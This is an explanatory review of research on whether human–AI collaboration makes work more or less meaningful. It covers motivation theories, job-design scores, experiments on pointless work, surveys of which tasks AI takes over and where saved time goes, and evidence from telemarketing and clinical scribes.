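# Productivity and meaningful work in human–AI collaboration

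## What makes work meaningful, and how it is measured

In human–AI collaboration, a person and an AI system work together, whether the system suggests, drafts, checks or decides. In recent years the systems have mostly been generative, producing text, images or code on request. Much of the research on them is about how much faster people work with AI and how good the results are. A smaller body of research, spread across psychology, economics and philosophy, is about what the work is like for the person doing it. It draws on theories of motivation that predate the technology by decades.

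A hypothetical copywriter at an advertising agency used to think about a product for a day and write four or five versions of an advertisement before choosing one. Now an AI system gives her thirty drafts in a minute, and she picks the most promising, corrects it and sends it to the client. She finishes far more campaigns than before, and the clients are just as happy. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, expect this kind of job to become common, with AI producing the first version and people evaluating, refining and validating it. She is not clearly worse off, since the AI took over some drudgery along with the drafting, and she may like going home on time. We still need to know whether the job has also lost something that made it worth doing, and how anyone could tell.

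### Enjoyment, satisfaction, motivation and meaning

Asking a worker whether she likes her job combines several things that researchers measure separately, so her answer would not show whether she finds the work meaningful. Enjoyment is how pleasant an activity feels while she is doing it. Job satisfaction is her overall judgement of the job, including pay, hours and the boss. Intrinsic motivation is doing an activity because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, not for pay or praise. Task meaning is her judgement that one particular activity, such as correcting a draft, is significant and worthwhile, and work meaning is the same judgement about the whole job. Nikolova and colleagues insist on separating task meaning from work meaning. The distinction matters because experiments usually change the point of a single task, while surveys of workers usually ask about the job.

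These rewards don't always go together. The copywriter may enjoy flicking through thirty drafts and still think the activity trivial. She may become more satisfied with her job because she leaves at five, but less interested in the work itself. Or she may come to dislike the checking but find the job more worthwhile than before, because her advertisements for a vaccination campaign now reach twice as many people. Studies of real workers also find differences between the measures, though smaller ones. Nikolova and colleagues cite Finnish research in which people who used AI more intensively were no more satisfied with their jobs but were slightly more engaged in them. They also cite work by Giuntella and colleagues, who found that AI exposure was generally unrelated to job and life satisfaction, although direct work with AI was associated with slightly lower well-being. Studies that follow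 the same people and show one reward rising as another falls are harder to find.

Across the workforce, the measures tend to go together. Allan, Batz-Barbarich and colleagues (2019), in *Outcomes of Meaningful Work*, pooled 44 articles covering 23,144 people and found that meaningful work correlated at 0.70 or more with work engagement. That is a very strong association by the standards of psychology, but at 0.70 the two measures still share only about half their variation (0.70 squared is 0.49). The correlation also mostly reflects people in good jobs scoring well on everything, so a technology that takes away one reward of work and adds another need not move the measures in the same direction.

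Meaningful work and intrinsic motivation are also hard to measure. According to WorldatWork's *Meaningful Work Translates to Better Well-Being and Performance*, researchers have no agreed definition of meaningful work, and one literature review counted 28 scales for it. Fischer, Malycha and Schafmann (2019), in *The Influence of Intrinsic Motivation and Synergistic Extrinsic Motivators on Creativity*, surveyed 90 consultants and defined intrinsic motivation in the usual way, as working out of interest and enjoyment. They then dropped a standard question about how much enjoyment matters, reasoning that consultants have to do what the client brings them regardless. Their final four questions had a Cronbach's alpha, an index of how consistently the items on a scale rise and fall together, of 0.54, where researchers normally want at least 0.70. Two studies of "motivation" may therefore disagree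 because they asked about different things.

Some philosophers think that a questionnaire alone should not settle whether work is meaningful. Althorpe, in *What is Meaningful Work?*, accepts that work has to be meaningful *for* somebody, so the worker must feel that it is. But he says this feeling is not enough, because people adapt their feelings to their circumstances. A warehouse picker who scans and bins items all day may find the job meaningful because management has covered the walls with slogans, because the alternatives are worse, or because believing it helps to get through the shift. If the feeling were enough, Althorpe argues, even Sisyphus, condemned in Greek myth to roll a boulder uphill for ever, would have meaningful work as long as he felt that he did. Althorpe concludes that meaningful work must also be reasonably complex and must involve the worker in decisions about what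 it contributes and to whom.

One can resist this argument by accepting the conclusion about Sisyphus, and it is somewhat high-handed to tell a contented picker that she is mistaken about her own job. But the argument applies directly to the copywriter. If she reports that her work is as meaningful a year after the change as it was before, either the new job is as good as the old one or she has learned to expect less. Her answer doesn't show which, and almost all the empirical research relies on such answers.

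### Autonomy, competence and relatedness

Psychologists have a well-developed account of why selecting drafts might feel different from writing them. *Self-Determination Theory and the Facilitation of Intrinsic Motivation, Social Development, and Well-Being* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) traces motivation to three innate needs: autonomy, the sense of deciding for oneself what to do and how; competence, the sense of using and developing one's abilities effectively; and relatedness, the sense of connection with other people. Surroundings that satisfy these needs sustain intrinsic motivation, while those that thwart them weaken it. In the studies that Ryan and Deci review, threats, deadlines, directives and imposed goals reduce intrinsic motivation, while choice and opportunities for self-direction raise it. They report that expected rewards that depend on performance also reduce it, but acknowledge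 a long dispute with researchers who interpret the evidence differently.

The needs interact. Positive feedback raises intrinsic motivation by making people feel competent, but only if they also feel that the behaviour was their own doing. A client's praise for an advertisement the copywriter wrote makes her feel competent, but praise for one she picked out of thirty may not, unless she regards the picking as the achievement.

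Ryan and Deci also limit the theory's claims about intrinsic motivation to activities that interest the person to begin with. If the copywriter never found it interesting to write the small print on a loan advertisement, she had no intrinsic motivation to lose. Her autonomy in dull work depends on how far she has made its purpose her own. Ryan and Deci compare a student who does homework because she sees its value for her chosen career with one who does it only because her parents insist. Neither does it for fun, but the first acts with much more autonomy. Deci, Olafsen and Ryan (2017), in *Self-Determination Theory in Work Organizations*, therefore group intrinsic motivation and fully internalised extrinsic motivation as "autonomous motivation". A copywriter who finds checking tedious but believes firmly in accurate advertising could be well motivated in this sense.

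Relatedness gets less attention than the other two needs, and Ryan and Deci treat it as a less direct support for intrinsic motivation. It may matter more for people's attitudes to their job as a whole. Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson pooled earlier research in *Integrating motivational, social, and contextual work design features* and found that the social characteristics of work explained 17% of the variation in job satisfaction and 24% in intentions to quit, beyond what motivational characteristics such as autonomy explained. If the copywriter used to talk her ideas over with an art director and now tries them out on software, a survey that covers only skill and control will miss the change.

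### The job characteristics model

Self-determination theory concerns people's needs. To say what it is about a *job* that meets them, researchers have long turned to the job characteristics model. Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, argued that people motivate themselves when they learn that they personally have done well at something they care about. That requires three states of mind: the work must seem meaningful, the worker must feel responsible for the result, and she must know how it turned out. Hackman and Oldham linked these states to five features of jobs. Skill variety (using several different abilities), task identity (completing a whole piece of work from beginning to end) and task significance (affecting other people's lives or work) make a job seem meaningful. Autonomy produces responsibility, and feedback from the work itself supplies knowledge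 of results. They combined the five into a single score:

Motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Employees rate each feature from 1 to 7, so the score runs from 1 to 343. The copywriter and her ratings below are invented.

| Feature | Drafting | Selecting and correcting | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | 6 | 3 | She judges and edits but seldom invents |
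| Task identity | 6 | 3 | She no longer takes an advertisement from blank page to finished copy |
| Task significance | 6 | 6 | The same public sees the result |
| Autonomy | 6 | 4 | She chooses among options that she did not frame |
| Feedback | 5 | 5 | Campaign results reach her as before |
| **Motivating potential** | **180** | **80** | |

Before the change, the score is 6 × 6 × 5 = 180. Afterwards, the three meaning features average 4, so the score is 4 × 4 × 5 = 80. The score has dropped by 56%, although no single rating has fallen by more than half.

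The size of that drop depends heavily on multiplying the ratings, which researchers have disputed from the start. Hackman and Oldham multiplied because they thought a job with no autonomy or no feedback could not motivate anyone, however varied or significant it was. Yet when they tested the model on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organisations, adding the five ratings predicted people's answers slightly better. The sum correlated at 0.51 with internal work motivation (feeling good about doing the job well and bad about doing it poorly), against 0.46 for the product; for general satisfaction the figures were 0.52 and 0.49. Hackman and Oldham considered the differences too small to matter in practice. In *A review of research on the Job Characteristics Model*, Boonzaier, Ficker and Rust (2001) reviewed the later studies, including a meta-analysis of nearly 200 of them, and recommended adding,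 though they found one small study, of 94 nursing employees, that favoured the product.

Adding the copywriter's ratings gives 29 before and 21 after, a fall of 28%, which looks much smaller than the fall in the product. Most of the contrast comes from comparing percentages on scales of different lengths. Measured against the full range of each scale, she has lost 29% by the product and 27% by the sum. The formulas give very different results only in extreme cases. If the agency required her to approve whichever draft the software ranks highest, so that her autonomy fell to 1, the product would drop from 80 to 20, while the sum would drop only from 21 to 18. Multiplying makes sense if a person with no say gets almost nothing out of a varied and important job, but the evidence so far gives that belief little support.

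People also differ in how much they respond to a rich job. Hackman and Oldham found a correlation of 0.52 between motivating potential and internal motivation among employees who most wanted to grow and develop, but only 0.27 among those who wanted it least. Motivating potential is also linked much more weakly to performance than to attitudes. It correlated at only 0.24 with managers' ratings of how well people worked, and Boonzaier and colleagues found the same gap throughout the later literature. Part of the gap may arise because employees described their jobs and their feelings on the same questionnaire. A score of 80 is therefore a reason to expect a less motivated copywriter, but a poor guide to whether her advertisements will get worse.

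### What happens when work is pointless

Questionnaires don't show whether a loss of meaning changes what people do. The classic evidence that it does comes from an experiment in *Man's search for meaning* (Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec, 2008), which kept the task and the pay the same and varied only whether the work seemed to have a point. Forty male Harvard undergraduates were paid to assemble Lego Bionicles, 40-piece figures that took about ten minutes each. The first figure earned $2.00, the second $1.89, and each later one 11 cents less than the one before. Each student decided when to stop. For half of them, the finished figures piled up on the desk. For the other half, in the "Sisyphus" condition, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student was building the next, then handed back the same pieces.

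Students whose figures piled up built 10.6 on average, compared with 7.2 in the Sisyphus condition. The median student stopped at a pay rate of $1.01 when the figures piled up and $1.40 in the Sisyphus condition, so pointlessness raised the pay people required by about 40%. It also weakened the link between skill and effort. Faster builders made many more figures when the figures piled up (a correlation of 0.84 between speed and output), but in the Sisyphus condition the correlation was only 0.25 and not statistically significant.

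An experiment by Ariely and colleagues suggests that simply ignoring people's work discourages them about as much as destroying it. The researchers asked 104 people at MIT to find pairs of the letter "s" on sheets of random letters, for pay that fell with each sheet. One group wrote their names on each sheet, and the experimenter looked it over and filed it. They completed 9.0 sheets on average. For a second group, the experimenter put each sheet on a pile without looking at it, and they completed 6.8. A third group watched their sheets go straight into a shredder and completed 6.3, which is not reliably different from 6.8.

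The samples are small, the participants were students at two elite universities, and a single session cannot show whether people get used to pointless work over months. Ariely and colleagues also inferred meaning from effort, but a student who watches someone dismantle his Bionicle may stop because he feels insulted. The letter sheets are a closer comparison for the copywriter than the Bionicles, because her advertisements do appear and her work is not undone. But if the client credits the software and nobody notices what she changed, her position is similar to that of the participants whose sheets were put on the pile unread.

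### Estimating what goes into work meaning

Those experiments show that meaning matters for effort on a task, but not which features of a real job produce it, or in what proportions. In *What is Meaningful Work?*, De Schouwer, Deneus and Forti (2025) estimate a "production function" for work meaning, the economists' term for an equation that relates inputs to an output. The inputs are the three needs of self-determination theory plus social impact, the sense of doing good for other people or society.

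De Schouwer and colleagues use data from the American Working Conditions Survey, which questioned a representative panel of US workers in four waves between 2015 and 2018. The sample has almost 5,000 observations on more than 1,600 people. They measure work meaning with three questions about how often the job gives a worker the feeling of doing useful work, the satisfaction of work well done, and a sense of personal accomplishment. Because the same people answered repeatedly, the researchers can compare each worker's answers across years, which removes the effect of lasting differences in temperament or in how people use a five-point scale.

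| Input | What the survey asked about | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social impact | Making a positive impact on society | 0.44 | 0.33 to 0.54 |
| Autonomy | Applying one's own ideas, taking breaks at will, helping to improve how work is organised | 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.72 |
| Relatedness | Appreciation, cooperation, fair handling of conflicts, liking colleagues | 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.26 |
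| Competence | Using one's talents, unforeseen problems, complex tasks, learning new things | 0.02 | −0.94 to 1.06 |

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output associated with a 1% change in one input when the other inputs stay the same. On these estimates, 1% more social impact is associated with 0.44% more work meaning. Because people don't experience meaning in percentages, the figures are most useful as relative weights. At average levels of everything else, social impact has nearly 1.5 times the weight of autonomy and almost three times the weight of relatedness.

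The near-zero weight on competence is too uncertain to show that skill does not matter, so it offers little reassurance about the copywriter, whose main loss is in the use of her skills. The interval in the table runs from a large negative effect to a large positive one. This largely removes the conflict with Hackman and Oldham's data, in which skill variety was the strongest single predictor of whether people found their work meaningful, slightly ahead of task significance. Three of the four competence questions allowed only yes or no, and between 76% and 88% of workers said yes, so the answers varied little. Answers to the fourth, about using one's talents fully, tracked social impact closely, which makes the two hard to separate. Two of the three questions that define work meaning, on work well done and personal accomplishment, also sound rather like competence themselves.

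Comparing workers with themselves over time does not remove every problem either. Most people who kept the same employer and supervisor still changed their answers from wave to wave. Some will have had new duties, but a good or bad year at home could also raise or lower all of a person's answers together.

De Schouwer and colleagues sort workers into three types by how their answers change. "Self-Reliant" workers, about 27% of the sample, draw more of their meaning from competence (an elasticity of 0.18) and little from relatedness (0.06). "Community-Oriented" workers, about half of the sample, rely on social impact and relatedness and get almost nothing from competence (0.01). "Multi-Source" workers, the remaining quarter, draw on social impact, autonomy and relatedness together. Social impact matters most in every group. The competence estimates are again imprecise, and even the 0.18 is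 not reliably different from zero. Still, if the types are real, two copywriters could react quite differently to the same software, and an average of their reactions would not accurately describe either one.

### Putting a price on it

De Schouwer and colleagues estimate the compensating differential for work meaning, which is the pay workers give up to have more of it. Comparing the wages of people in more and less meaningful jobs gives an estimate of only about $23 a month for one standard deviation (SD) of work meaning. But highly productive people tend to get both better pay and more meaningful work, which hides any trade-off between the two. To account for this, they predict each person's years of schooling from wages and work meaning together, use the prediction as an index of productivity, and compare the pay of people with similar scores. This raises the estimate to $214 a month,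 or about 4.7% of earnings.

The 95% interval runs from $31 to $400, so the estimate's order of magnitude is more reliable than its exact value. The method also assumes that schooling is unrelated to how much people care about meaning, which is doubtful if a university education changes what people want from a job. But other approaches give similar estimates. In a choice experiment attached to the same survey, Maestas and colleagues found that workers would give up about 3.6% of their pay for social impact.

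Multiplying the $214 price by each input's elasticity gives a price for that input. One SD of social impact is worth about $94 a month (0.44 × $214), and one SD of autonomy about $65. De Schouwer and colleagues report that social impact is worth more ($121) to people whose jobs offer little autonomy, competence or relatedness, and less ($67) to people whose jobs offer plenty. This contrast is only tentative, because the interaction terms behind it are individually too small to distinguish from zero.

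A particular person may lose more or less than these sums when her job changes, because a market price reflects the worker who is just undecided between a more meaningful job and a better-paid one. Suppose the copywriter's job loses one SD of meaning, and she would have given up $600 a month to keep it. If the agency raised her pay by the market price of $214, she would still be $386 a month worse off by her own reckoning. A colleague who took the job for its location and would have paid only $50 a month for that meaning would be $164 a month better off with the same raise. The agency may also not raise pay at all. The $214 is an estimate of how pay and meaning trade off across jobs that people have chosen, but the copywriter's job changed after she had chosen it. Whether her wage rises depends on what other employers offer and on how many people can now do her work.

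## Which tasks AI takes over: the dull or the rewarding

The copywriter in the previous section lost drafting, her most skilled work, to the software. If it had taken over her invoices instead, she would have saved time and kept the work she liked. The effect of AI on a job therefore depends partly on which tasks it takes over, apart from how it changes the tasks that remain.

### The composition effect

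A job is made up of tasks, and how rewarding the average hour is depends on how much time a worker spends on each. The average hour becomes more rewarding if AI takes over the dull tasks and less rewarding if it takes over the interesting ones. This composition effect occurs even when the remaining tasks are no more or less rewarding than before.

Suppose the copywriter works 40 hours a week and rates how meaningful each task is from 0 to 10. Her ratings stay the same throughout.

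| | Drafting (rated 8) | Clients and colleagues (rated 7) | Invoices and formatting (rated 3) | Average hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 16 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 5.8 |
| AI saves ten hours of invoices and formatting | 16 hours | 8 hours | 6 hours | 6.7 |
| AI saves ten hours of drafting | 6 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 5.1 |

The first average is (16 × 8 + 8 × 7 + 16 × 3) / 40 = 5.8. The other two assume that she goes home ten hours earlier. If she keeps working, the average also depends on how she uses the freed time. She could spend ten hours freed from invoices on drafting, which would raise the average to about 7. If the software takes over ten hours of drafting instead, she might have to spend that time checking its drafts. If she rates checking at 4, the average falls to 4.8.

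Real jobs are less tidy than this example. The copywriter may enjoy her twenty-sixth hour of drafting much less than her sixth, and some people like an hour of invoices as a rest from thinking. A task that takes two hours a week may also affect her view of the whole job by more than its share of her time. Still, the example shows that we need to find out whether AI mostly takes over the tasks people rate at 3 or the ones they rate at 8.

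### Creativity and enjoyment in exposed tasks

In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that AI tends to take the interesting work and leave the routine work to humans, the reverse of what people often expect. They took tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation, and recruited 202 US workers through Prolific, an online platform for paid surveys. The workers rated 171 tasks they knew well, answering 33 questions about each on a five-point scale. The questions included whether the task felt pointless, needed new ideas or empathy, and made the worker happy.

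Because 171 tasks are a small part of what the workforce does, the researchers then had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o play a worker in each occupation. It rated 10,131 tasks using the same questions and gave a short reason before each rating.

To decide which tasks AI could affect, Ranjit and colleagues used an index from *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2023). The index compares each task's description with the titles and abstracts of 24,758 AI patents filed in the United States between 2015 and 2022. A neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and a task's score is its similarity to the closest patent. Ranjit and colleagues treated tasks scoring above the 75th percentile as exposed. Within computer-based work, they compared 3,179 exposed tasks with 2,349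 unexposed ones, allowing for differences between sectors and occupations.

Seven of the 33 questions showed a gap that was both statistically significant and at least 0.1 points wide:

| What the task involves | Exposed minus unexposed, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New ideas or creativity | +0.29 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Feeling happy and positive | +0.13 | 0.09 to 0.17 |
| Freedom in how to do it | +0.11 | 0.08 to 0.15 |
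| Feeling socially supported | −0.11 | −0.17 to −0.04 |
| Building relationships | −0.15 | −0.22 to −0.09 |
| Responding to other people's emotions | −0.21 | −0.29 to −0.12 |
| In-person interaction | −0.23 | −0.31 to −0.16 |

Tasks exposed to AI include an art director's basic layouts and an actuary's probability tables for natural disasters. Unexposed tasks include counselling students and presenting offers to home sellers.

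These gaps are small. The largest, for creativity, is 0.23 SD, which means a randomly chosen exposed task would be rated more creative than a randomly chosen unexposed one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. The 26 questions without a notable gap included one on whether the task felt meaningful and worthwhile and another on a sense of accomplishment. On these ratings, exposed tasks are a little more creative, pleasant and free, but there is no clear sign that people find them more meaningful.

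If AI took over the exposed tasks, the remaining hours would involve slightly less creativity and freedom but more contact with other people. De Schouwer and colleagues estimate that autonomy has about twice the weight of relatedness in work meaning, but the weight of competence is almost unknown. The net composition effect on work meaning could therefore be a small loss or a small gain.

### Doubts about patents and simulated workers

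AI exposure differs from adoption. A patent shows that somebody thought an invention worth protecting, but the invention may not work, and employers may not have bought it. Matching task descriptions to patents also produces some strange pairs. For example, machine-tool operators enter changes to machine programs, and the closest patent Septiandri and colleagues found for this task is about recording network settings on a blockchain.

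The patents also stop in 2022, just as capable chatbots were reaching the public. Septiandri and colleagues rank proofreaders among the 20 occupations that AI affects least. But the AI experts consulted for *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) put proofreading among the occupations in which AI could do most tasks entirely on its own. The experts' assessment of proofreading is far more believable than the patent-based ranking.

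People who get an AI tool at work may find it most useful for the duller parts of their job. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) followed users of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, who found it most helpful for structured, text-based tasks. Administrative staff rated it more useful than scientific staff did, and the scientists saw limited benefit for complex research questions. A study of one product in one kind of workplace can't settle the matter, but these findings are the opposite of what one would expect from the exposure scores.

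The simulated ratings are a more serious problem. GPT-4o's ratings differed from a human worker's by 1.1 points on average, only slightly more than workers differed from one another. Averaging over thousands of tasks removes most random disagreement but not a consistent bias, and a bias of a few tenths of a point would be enough to produce every gap in the table.

Ranjit and colleagues defend the simulation by showing that agreement among the workers' ratings rose from 0.63 to 0.74 (where 1 is perfect) when they added the model as another rater. But when they shuffled the model's ratings so that the numbers had no connection with the tasks, agreement still rose by 0.079, compared with 0.108 for the real ratings. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from adding a steady rater and was unrelated to the tasks.

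The link between creativity and exposure may also be partly circular, because GPT-4o judged how creative a task was from the same one-sentence description that the exposure index compares with patents. A description with words such as "design" or "develop" may sound creative to a language model and also resemble a patent, whatever the work is like in practice.

The workers' own ratings of the 171 tasks are therefore the best check. They agree in direction with the simulated ratings on six of the seven questions, all except creativity, which had the largest gap. Ranjit and colleagues suggest that the workers underestimated how novel their tasks were, but it seems at least as likely that people who do a task every week know how much creativity it takes.

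### The manner of the AI

A badly designed AI system could make the rest of a job more irritating, even if it takes over the right tasks. Ranjit and colleagues therefore asked 197 developers which of 12 traits they would build into an AI system for the same tasks, and compared their answers with what workers wanted. They conclude that workers prefer systems that are straightforward, tolerant and practical, while developers aim for polite, strict and imaginative ones. Both groups wanted systems that adapt to the individual and accept being challenged.

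The largest disagreement was over whether the system should be polite "even if that means not being fully honest". The gap averaged 1.6 points in the 16 sectors where it was statistically significant, and was widest in production and engineering, where few engineers would want a machine that reports faults to put politeness before honesty.

These figures come from simulated workers and developers. In the human ratings, politeness was still among the four widest disagreements, but the other two main contrasts, tolerant against strict and practical against imaginative, were not. The finding about strictness may be backwards. Higher ratings mean stricter, Ranjit and colleagues subtract the developers' rating from the workers', and every large gap between sectors is positive. Read literally, that means the workers wanted the stricter systems. The human developers were also mostly software, data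 and IT staff who use AI regularly, and they may have little say over the tools other people get at work.

### What workers want to hand over

A different approach is to ask workers which tasks they would like AI to take over. Between January and May 2025, Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer-based tasks. The workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do a task completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

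Workers' average rating of how much they wanted AI to take over a task was above the midpoint of 3 for 46.1% of tasks, but for only 17.1% in arts, design and media. When workers were at least moderately in favour of AI taking over a task, their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work (69% of cases), and 47% mentioned that the task was repetitive. One person in arts, design and media wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but specified "No content creation."

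Across all tasks, people were less inclined to want automation for tasks they enjoyed more, with a rank correlation of −0.28. This link is weak, and people would hand over plenty of pleasant tasks and keep plenty of dull ones. Fear of losing the job had a similar correlation with the wish to automate, −0.22. Shao and colleagues asked people to think about enjoyment and job security just before asking about automation, which may have made both links look stronger than they are.

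Fifty-two AI experts separately rated how well the AI systems of early 2025 could do each task. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.17) with what workers wanted to automate, so AI was only slightly better at the tasks that workers wanted to lose than at those they wanted to keep. AI can now do many more of these tasks, and fewer of the ones that workers would rather keep are still beyond it.

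Shao and colleagues also matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to tasks to see where investment goes. They stress that 41% of the matches fell on tasks that workers did not much want to automate, but the other 59% fell on tasks that workers did want to automate. The start-ups were spread fairly evenly over wanted and unwanted, feasible and infeasible tasks. Investors seem to pay little attention to workers' wishes, but not to work against them.

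*Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) looked at meaning instead of enjoyment. It used the same 202 workers and 171 tasks as the study by Ranjit and colleagues, so the sample is not independent, but it relied only on the 620 ratings that the workers themselves gave. Five questions measured how pointless a task felt, such as whether anything important would change if the worker stopped doing it. They drew on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", which even the people who hold them consider useless.

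Among workers who do the same task, those who found it one standard deviation more pointless rated their wish to hand it to AI 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.30 to 0.48). They also rated its need for human involvement 0.22 points lower. An employer who automates a task for everyone will therefore please some staff and deprive others of work they value.

The second result deserves more caution than the first. Ghia and colleagues take it as a sign that pointless tasks are suitable for automation, but they measured workers' opinions and did not test any AI system. Preparing and reviewing legal documents was among the tasks that scored high on pointlessness. A lawyer who is tired of drafting wills may think they need less supervision than her clients would want.

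Together, the two surveys suggest that the composition effect would usually be favourable if workers decided what to automate. But Ranjit and colleagues point out that managers, vendors and technical teams usually make these decisions, often under pressure to improve efficiency. An employer who wants to cut costs gains most from automating expensive hours, which at the copywriter's agency are probably those spent drafting. A later section considers giving workers a say as one remedy.

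### A discredited study

A paper from November 2024 seemed to show what happens once AI has changed the mix of tasks, which surveys of preferences cannot do. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT, described a materials-science laboratory where AI had greatly increased scientific discovery but, in Futurism's summary, made the staff less happy. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the European Central Bank, the research service of the US Congress and major newspapers all referred to the paper.

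In May 2025, after a confidential review, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in Toner-Rodgers's paper. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the public archive where he had posted it. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the paper, added that nobody should rely on its findings in academic or public discussion. The reported fall in satisfaction is therefore not evidence, although articles from before May 2025 still quote it.

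### Where the saved time goes

Better evidence comes from South Korea, although it rests on workers' own reports. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. Just over half (51.8%) had used generative AI for work, and 37.4% had used it in the previous week. For each of their main tasks, these recent users reported how AI had changed their hours and their output, with output before AI set at 100. Workers also said whether each task gave them fulfilment or a sense of achievement.

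Suh and Oh interpret the answers with a model in which workers care about three things: what they can buy, their leisure, and the fulfilment they get from their tasks. They write fulfilment as

M = ω₁ℓ₁ + ω₂ℓ₂ + … + ωₙℓₙ

where ℓ is the time spent on a task and ω is how fulfilling that task is. This is the composition effect in symbols, with one important difference. Suh and Oh call M an average, but the formula is a sum. In the copywriter's example, the sum is 232 before AI. If she loses ten hours of invoices and goes home, the average hour improves but the sum falls to 202, because even invoices were worth something. The sum rises only if she puts the time into other tasks, and reaches 282 if she spends it all on drafting. In this model, losing drudgery makes work more fulfilling only if people fill the time with something better. Otherwise the gain comes as leisure.

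The model also accounts for the effort of using AI. If a worker's efficiency at a task is τ, AI changes it to (1 + α)τ − κ, where α is the improvement and κ is the efficiency lost to writing prompts, checking and coordinating. Suppose the copywriter finishes two pages an hour, and AI would raise that by half, to three. If prompting and checking reduce her output by 0.4 pages an hour, she finishes 2.6. A reduction of 1.2 would leave her with 1.8, fewer than she finishes alone.

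Recent users reported that AI had cut their working time by 3.8% on average, although about half saw almost no change. A single task accounted for around 70% of the time a typical user saved, so for most people the composition effect depends on whether they liked that task. The largest savings were in problem-solving and data analysis (11.8%) and in preparing educational materials (9.8%), tasks that many analysts and teachers would count among the better parts of their jobs.

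People who saved more time did not produce more (the correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gains mainly as leisure on the job. The share of the working day that users spent on breaks and idle time did rise by 1.3 percentage points, but that is only about half an hour in a 40-hour week, while a 3.8% time saving is about an hour and a half. Extra leisure at work therefore seems to account for only part of the time saved.

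The near-zero correlation is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it shows only that people with large time savings did not report larger output gains than people with small ones. Average output could still have risen in both groups, and errors in recalling hours and output would push the correlation towards zero. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Professional and administrative users supposedly saved the most time, but their averages of 2.8% and 1.9% are both below the overall average of 3.8%. A second Bank of Korea paper by Suh, Oh and a colleague also found no link between time saved and output, according to Central Banking's *Time saved by AI does not increase output* in June 2026. Its estimate of the time saved, 3.9%, is so close to the first paper's that both may well use the same survey.

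Suh and Oh found no common pattern in whether the freed time went into fulfilling work. The share of time that people spent on fulfilling tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others, and they give no overall figure. Users who saved more time did report a larger improvement in job satisfaction, even when their output had changed by the same amount. Saving an extra 10% of working time went with a gain of about 0.4 points on a scale from −5 to +5. This fits the idea that people value the leisure, whether or not they keep the work they find fulfilling, but enthusiasm for AI could also lead the same people to report both more time saved and more satisfaction.

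## How AI can make work more rewarding

Suh and Oh found relatively few Korean workers whose satisfaction clearly rose because of both the time they saved and their remaining tasks. The optimistic case for AI goes beyond free time, because what slows people down at work is often also what they dislike. A salesperson who spends the morning being hung up on is unproductive and miserable, and so is a support agent who can't answer a customer's question. If AI takes over the dull calls, supplies the missing answer, or lets people do work that used to need a specialist, output and enjoyment could rise together.

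### Relief from routine

Jia, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity*, tested this at a telemarketing company that sells credit cards. The work involves calling people to find out whether they are interested, then persuading those who are to take a card. The researchers randomly assigned 3,144 prospective customers either to all-human teams or to teams in which a conversational bot made the first approach from a script and passed serious prospects to a human agent. They divided the 40 agents into a more skilled and a less skilled group. They measured creativity by how often agents successfully answered questions that the bot's training did not cover.

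Agents working with the bot answered 2.33 times as many of these questions and sold nearly twice as many cards, according to the Translational Research Center's *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (2025), a summary from Temple University. Skilled agents accounted for most of the gain.

Luo, Jia and colleagues also interviewed 28 agents for *From Mundane to Creative*. Agents said they had regarded the first stage as hard labour, made up largely of failed connections, hang-ups and very short conversations. With the bot in place, almost every call they took was a real conversation. Skilled agents described better moods and higher morale, and used the new conversations to work out scripts for unusual situations. Less skilled agents felt nervous, demoralised and rejected, because the customers who now reached them were serious and asked difficult questions. Most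 skilled agents wanted the company to give the AI more to do, while many less skilled agents did not want its role expanded further.

Unlike the copywriter's remaining tasks in the previous section, the calls left to the agents became harder, since the easy calls had also given them some rest. Whether an agent enjoyed the change seems to have depended on whether she could cope with a day of nothing but difficult customers. The evidence on mood is much weaker than the evidence on sales because it comes from interviews, not before-and-after ratings. Luo and colleagues are also unclear about how the less skilled agents performed. They write that all groups did better with AI, but also that the sales figures supported these agents' complaints of having less success.

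More recent evidence on relief from routine work comes from studies of doctors. One found that doctors spent 49% of the office day on records and desk work and 27% face to face with patients. "Ambient scribes" are AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, pooled three studies and found that the odds of burnout were about half as high with a scribe (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.86). The result is fragile. The odds ratio they would expect in a new clinic ranges from 0.06 to 3.82, which includes a large increase in burnout. The users were volunteers who adopted the scribes early, and researchers rarely followed them for more than three months.

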